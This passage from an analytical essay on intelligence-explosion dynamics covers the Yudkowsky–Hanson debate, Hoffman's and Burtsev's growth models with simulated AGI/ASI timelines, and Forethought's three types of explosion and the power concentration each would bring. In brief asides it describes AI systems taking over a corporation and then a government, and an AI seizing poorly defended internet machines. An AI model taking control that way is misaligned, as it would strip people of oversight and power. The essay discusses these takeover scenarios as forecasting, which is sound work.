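He also kept the part of his argument about secrecy. Leaks and spying depend partly on human institutions, which may not speed up as much as research does. If a stolen design takes a year to reach a rival and efficiency doubles every month, the design is 12 doublings out of date when it arrives. A project that sells none of its innovations to protect its secrets may fall behind competitors that sell theirs, but a company can sell access to an AI system without revealing how it works.

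A corporation with such a lead might not need to fight anyone. Kokotajlo pictures it taking over its country's government through lobbying and activism, aided by advanced technology. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken over the corporation.

### One project or a shared economy?

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself, while Hanson expected improvements to spread through trade. They agreed on most of the factors that would determine which happened. Hanson wrote that the gap between the best competitor and the rest widens if winners gain an advantage in the next round, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they buy inputs from one another.

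Having more competitors has a mixed effect: the winner is likely to be further above the average but closer to second place.

Hanson's historical cases differ in how much the leader won. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more widely among competitors. Hanson attributes this wider spread mainly to information leaking more easily, helped by shared standards, and takes it as a hopeful sign for AI.

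Yudkowsky accepted the list but put most weight on the advantage that accumulates from earlier wins and on how quickly a competitor can use its output as input. He also pointed out that several developers can use the same design, but only one can control a given computer. An AI system that took over the internet's poorly defended machines could then defend them against other AI systems.

The two disagreed most directly about whether AI systems could share what they learn. Yudkowsky argued that two AI systems with different designs would in effect store their thoughts in different languages, so if both learned about apples, neither could simply import the other's concept of an apple. AI researchers at the time rarely reused knowledge from another system, because training their own from examples was easier. He therefore doubted that AI systems could improve together by trading knowledge and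 skills.

Hanson replied that most technologies start with many incompatible designs and then converge. Researchers who aim to publish papers have little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies that sell software work much harder at it. He also thought that AI would need an enormous amount of accumulated content, so people who started from scratch would rarely beat groups that shared their improvements.

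The development of language models supports Hanson's view on convergence. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and rival companies now build their models on it, so an improvement to one model often works in another. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's point still holds, because a laboratory can't simply copy one skill from a rival's model into its own. But if it has access to the rival model's answers, it can train its own model on them, which passes on some of the skill without requiring the models to share an internal language.

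Both sides' cases depend on whether a project would find sharing worthwhile, as well as whether sharing is possible. Ben Hoffman models how an AI project should divide its effort between improving its own software and earning money to buy hardware. In his model, intelligence is the product of hardware and software, each raised to some power. If the two powers are equal, the project grows fastest by splitting its effort equally, whatever the price of hardware. If the power on software is twice the power on hardware, the project should spend two-thirds of its effort on software.

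The two powers add up to the growth exponent, p. Growth is exponential if each power is 0.5 (p = 1) and faster than exponential if each is 0.6 (p = 1.2). Cheaper hardware or higher earnings let the project buy more but don't change the best way to divide its effort.

This result weakens the case that a project would improve itself in isolation, because trade can be faster even when self-improvement works well. But a project can trade for hardware without sharing its software. Hoffman concludes that a single winner is unlikely if projects license their algorithms to one another, since anyone could then assemble a leading AI system whenever it was profitable. If they keep their algorithms secret, the best project could have a substantial advantage, and the process would start to resemble the one Yudkowsky describes. The model treats each project separately, so we can't use it to predict which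 policy companies would choose.

### Crossing the threshold together

Sharing improvements can speed up the whole field as well as narrow the leader's advantage. Burtsev extends his reproduction number to several developers. He gives each developer one number for how strongly its improvements help its own later research, and one for how strongly they help each other developer's research. He arranges these numbers in a table and calculates its dominant eigenvalue, as Davidson and colleagues do for software and chips. If the eigenvalue is above 1, improvements amplify one another across developers.

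If each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.8 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.3 at the other, it leads to 1.1 in total. This is above the threshold of 1, so the two laboratories can amplify their improvements together, although neither could do so alone.

Two laboratories that are each below the threshold can exceed it together only if each helps the other. The network is above the threshold when the product of the two transfers exceeds the product of the laboratories' shortfalls from 1. Here each laboratory's number is 0.8, a shortfall of 0.2, so the product of the transfers must exceed 0.04. Transfers of 0.3 each way give 0.09, which is enough. If one laboratory receives 0.6 and gives nothing back, the product is zero and the network's number stays at 0.8. The secretive laboratory still benefits from the other's work, but the resulting gains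 don't return to the other laboratory.

Burtsev compares three networks, using his weakly self-amplifying scenario as the starting point:

- In the closed network, the leading laboratory is exactly at the threshold, the other two are below it, and they share little. Improvements take 0.3 years to return to research.
- In the open network, all three developers are below the threshold but share a great deal. They put in 20% less research effort than in the closed network, and the delay is 0.5 years.
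- In the global competition, rival blocs are each below the threshold and share unevenly, which gives the network a number of about 1.15. Research effort is 20% higher than in the closed network, and the delay is a full year.

The times below are for the first developer to reach AGI and the first to reach ASI:

| Network | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | AGI to ASI, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
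| Open network | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

The competing blocs reach AGI first because they put in the most effort, but the open network overtakes them and reaches ASI ten months earlier. It also reaches ASI almost four years before the closed laboratories, despite its lower effort and longer delay, which shows how much sharing can speed up progress in this model.

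Burtsev chose all these numbers for illustration, and several settings change between scenarios, so we can't say how much of each difference comes from sharing. Openness could also reduce effort by more than 20% if companies had less to gain from their discoveries.

Even so, a policy that prevents one company from gaining a large lead could leave everyone with less time to prepare. In the model's closed scenario, the gaps between laboratories gradually widen as each one's own feedback accumulates, which makes a dominant leader more likely. Sharing spreads improvements among developers but can shorten the time from AGI to ASI for all of them.

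### What today's race can tell us

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held first place in public rankings of AI models. These changes show that no lead has yet compounded into permanent dominance, but they don't show that p is below 1, because the race is close at first for every exponent in the table of three-month leads. A laboratory can also take first place just by releasing its model a few weeks before its rival.

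Researchers can also follow the race by measuring how long open models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady progress of 16 to 18 points a year would turn a lag of six months into a gap of eight or nine points. If progress sped up, the leader's advantage in points would grow even if the lag stayed at six months, so researchers need to track the gap in capability as well as the lag.

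Both measures cover released models, but the feedback loop depends on the models companies use internally. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research could be further ahead than it appears in the rankings. Open models also help followers catch up, so the lag depends partly on how much developers choose to share.

### Who owns the inputs to growth?

A developer that depends on someone else for chips or factories can't fully use its advantage. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes explosions by which parts of AI development must improve for progress to accelerate. A software explosion needs only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to design better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI and robots to build the chips and factories as well.

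| Type of explosion | Who controls it | Countries most likely to take part | Longest delay in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Months, to train a model |
| AI-technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Many months, to produce new chips |
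| Full-stack | Also the owners of much of industry, including mining, construction and energy | The countries above, China, the Gulf states and many others | Years, to build factories |

Power could become most concentrated in a software explosion. The leader already has its chips, so suppliers can't slow it down by refusing to sell more. Forethought thinks one country, or even one company, might pull far ahead. It expects this to happen in the United States, which has most of the leading developers and most of the world's AI computing power.

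If the leader needs better chips, the companies that design and make them have bargaining power. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. A full-stack explosion would spread power further and favour countries that can expand their industry quickly. Forethought suggests this might give authoritarian countries an advantage over democracies.

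But owning an essential input doesn't guarantee a share of power. A government could seize a factory on its territory, and a developer far ahead in software might design a substitute for a supplier's product. Forethought's categories are therefore a better guide to who has bargaining power at first than to who will have it in the end.

Forethought roughly estimates that, after full automation, progress would have about a 50% chance of accelerating through software alone, 75% with chip design as well, and 90% with chip production too. These estimates ignore obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Software alone is therefore the least likely of the three to accelerate, though it could concentrate power the most. Forethought also estimates that software could improve about a trillion-fold before reaching physical limits, and that better chip designs could add another factor of a million.

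The leader's advantage depends greatly on how far away the limit is. If p stayed at 1.2 and generations could keep getting shorter, a three-month lead would make the leader 1.9 times as efficient as its rival after a 1,000-fold gain, but about 86,000 times as efficient after a trillion-fold gain.

Forethought also describes a "bumpy" scenario in which a software explosion slows after roughly a 1,000-fold gain. Further progress then depends on better chips and more factories, and may take a long time to speed up again. The leading developer would start this period ahead in software, but it would need chip makers and other industries to go further. Its rivals would have years to catch up unless it had already used its lead to gain control of them.
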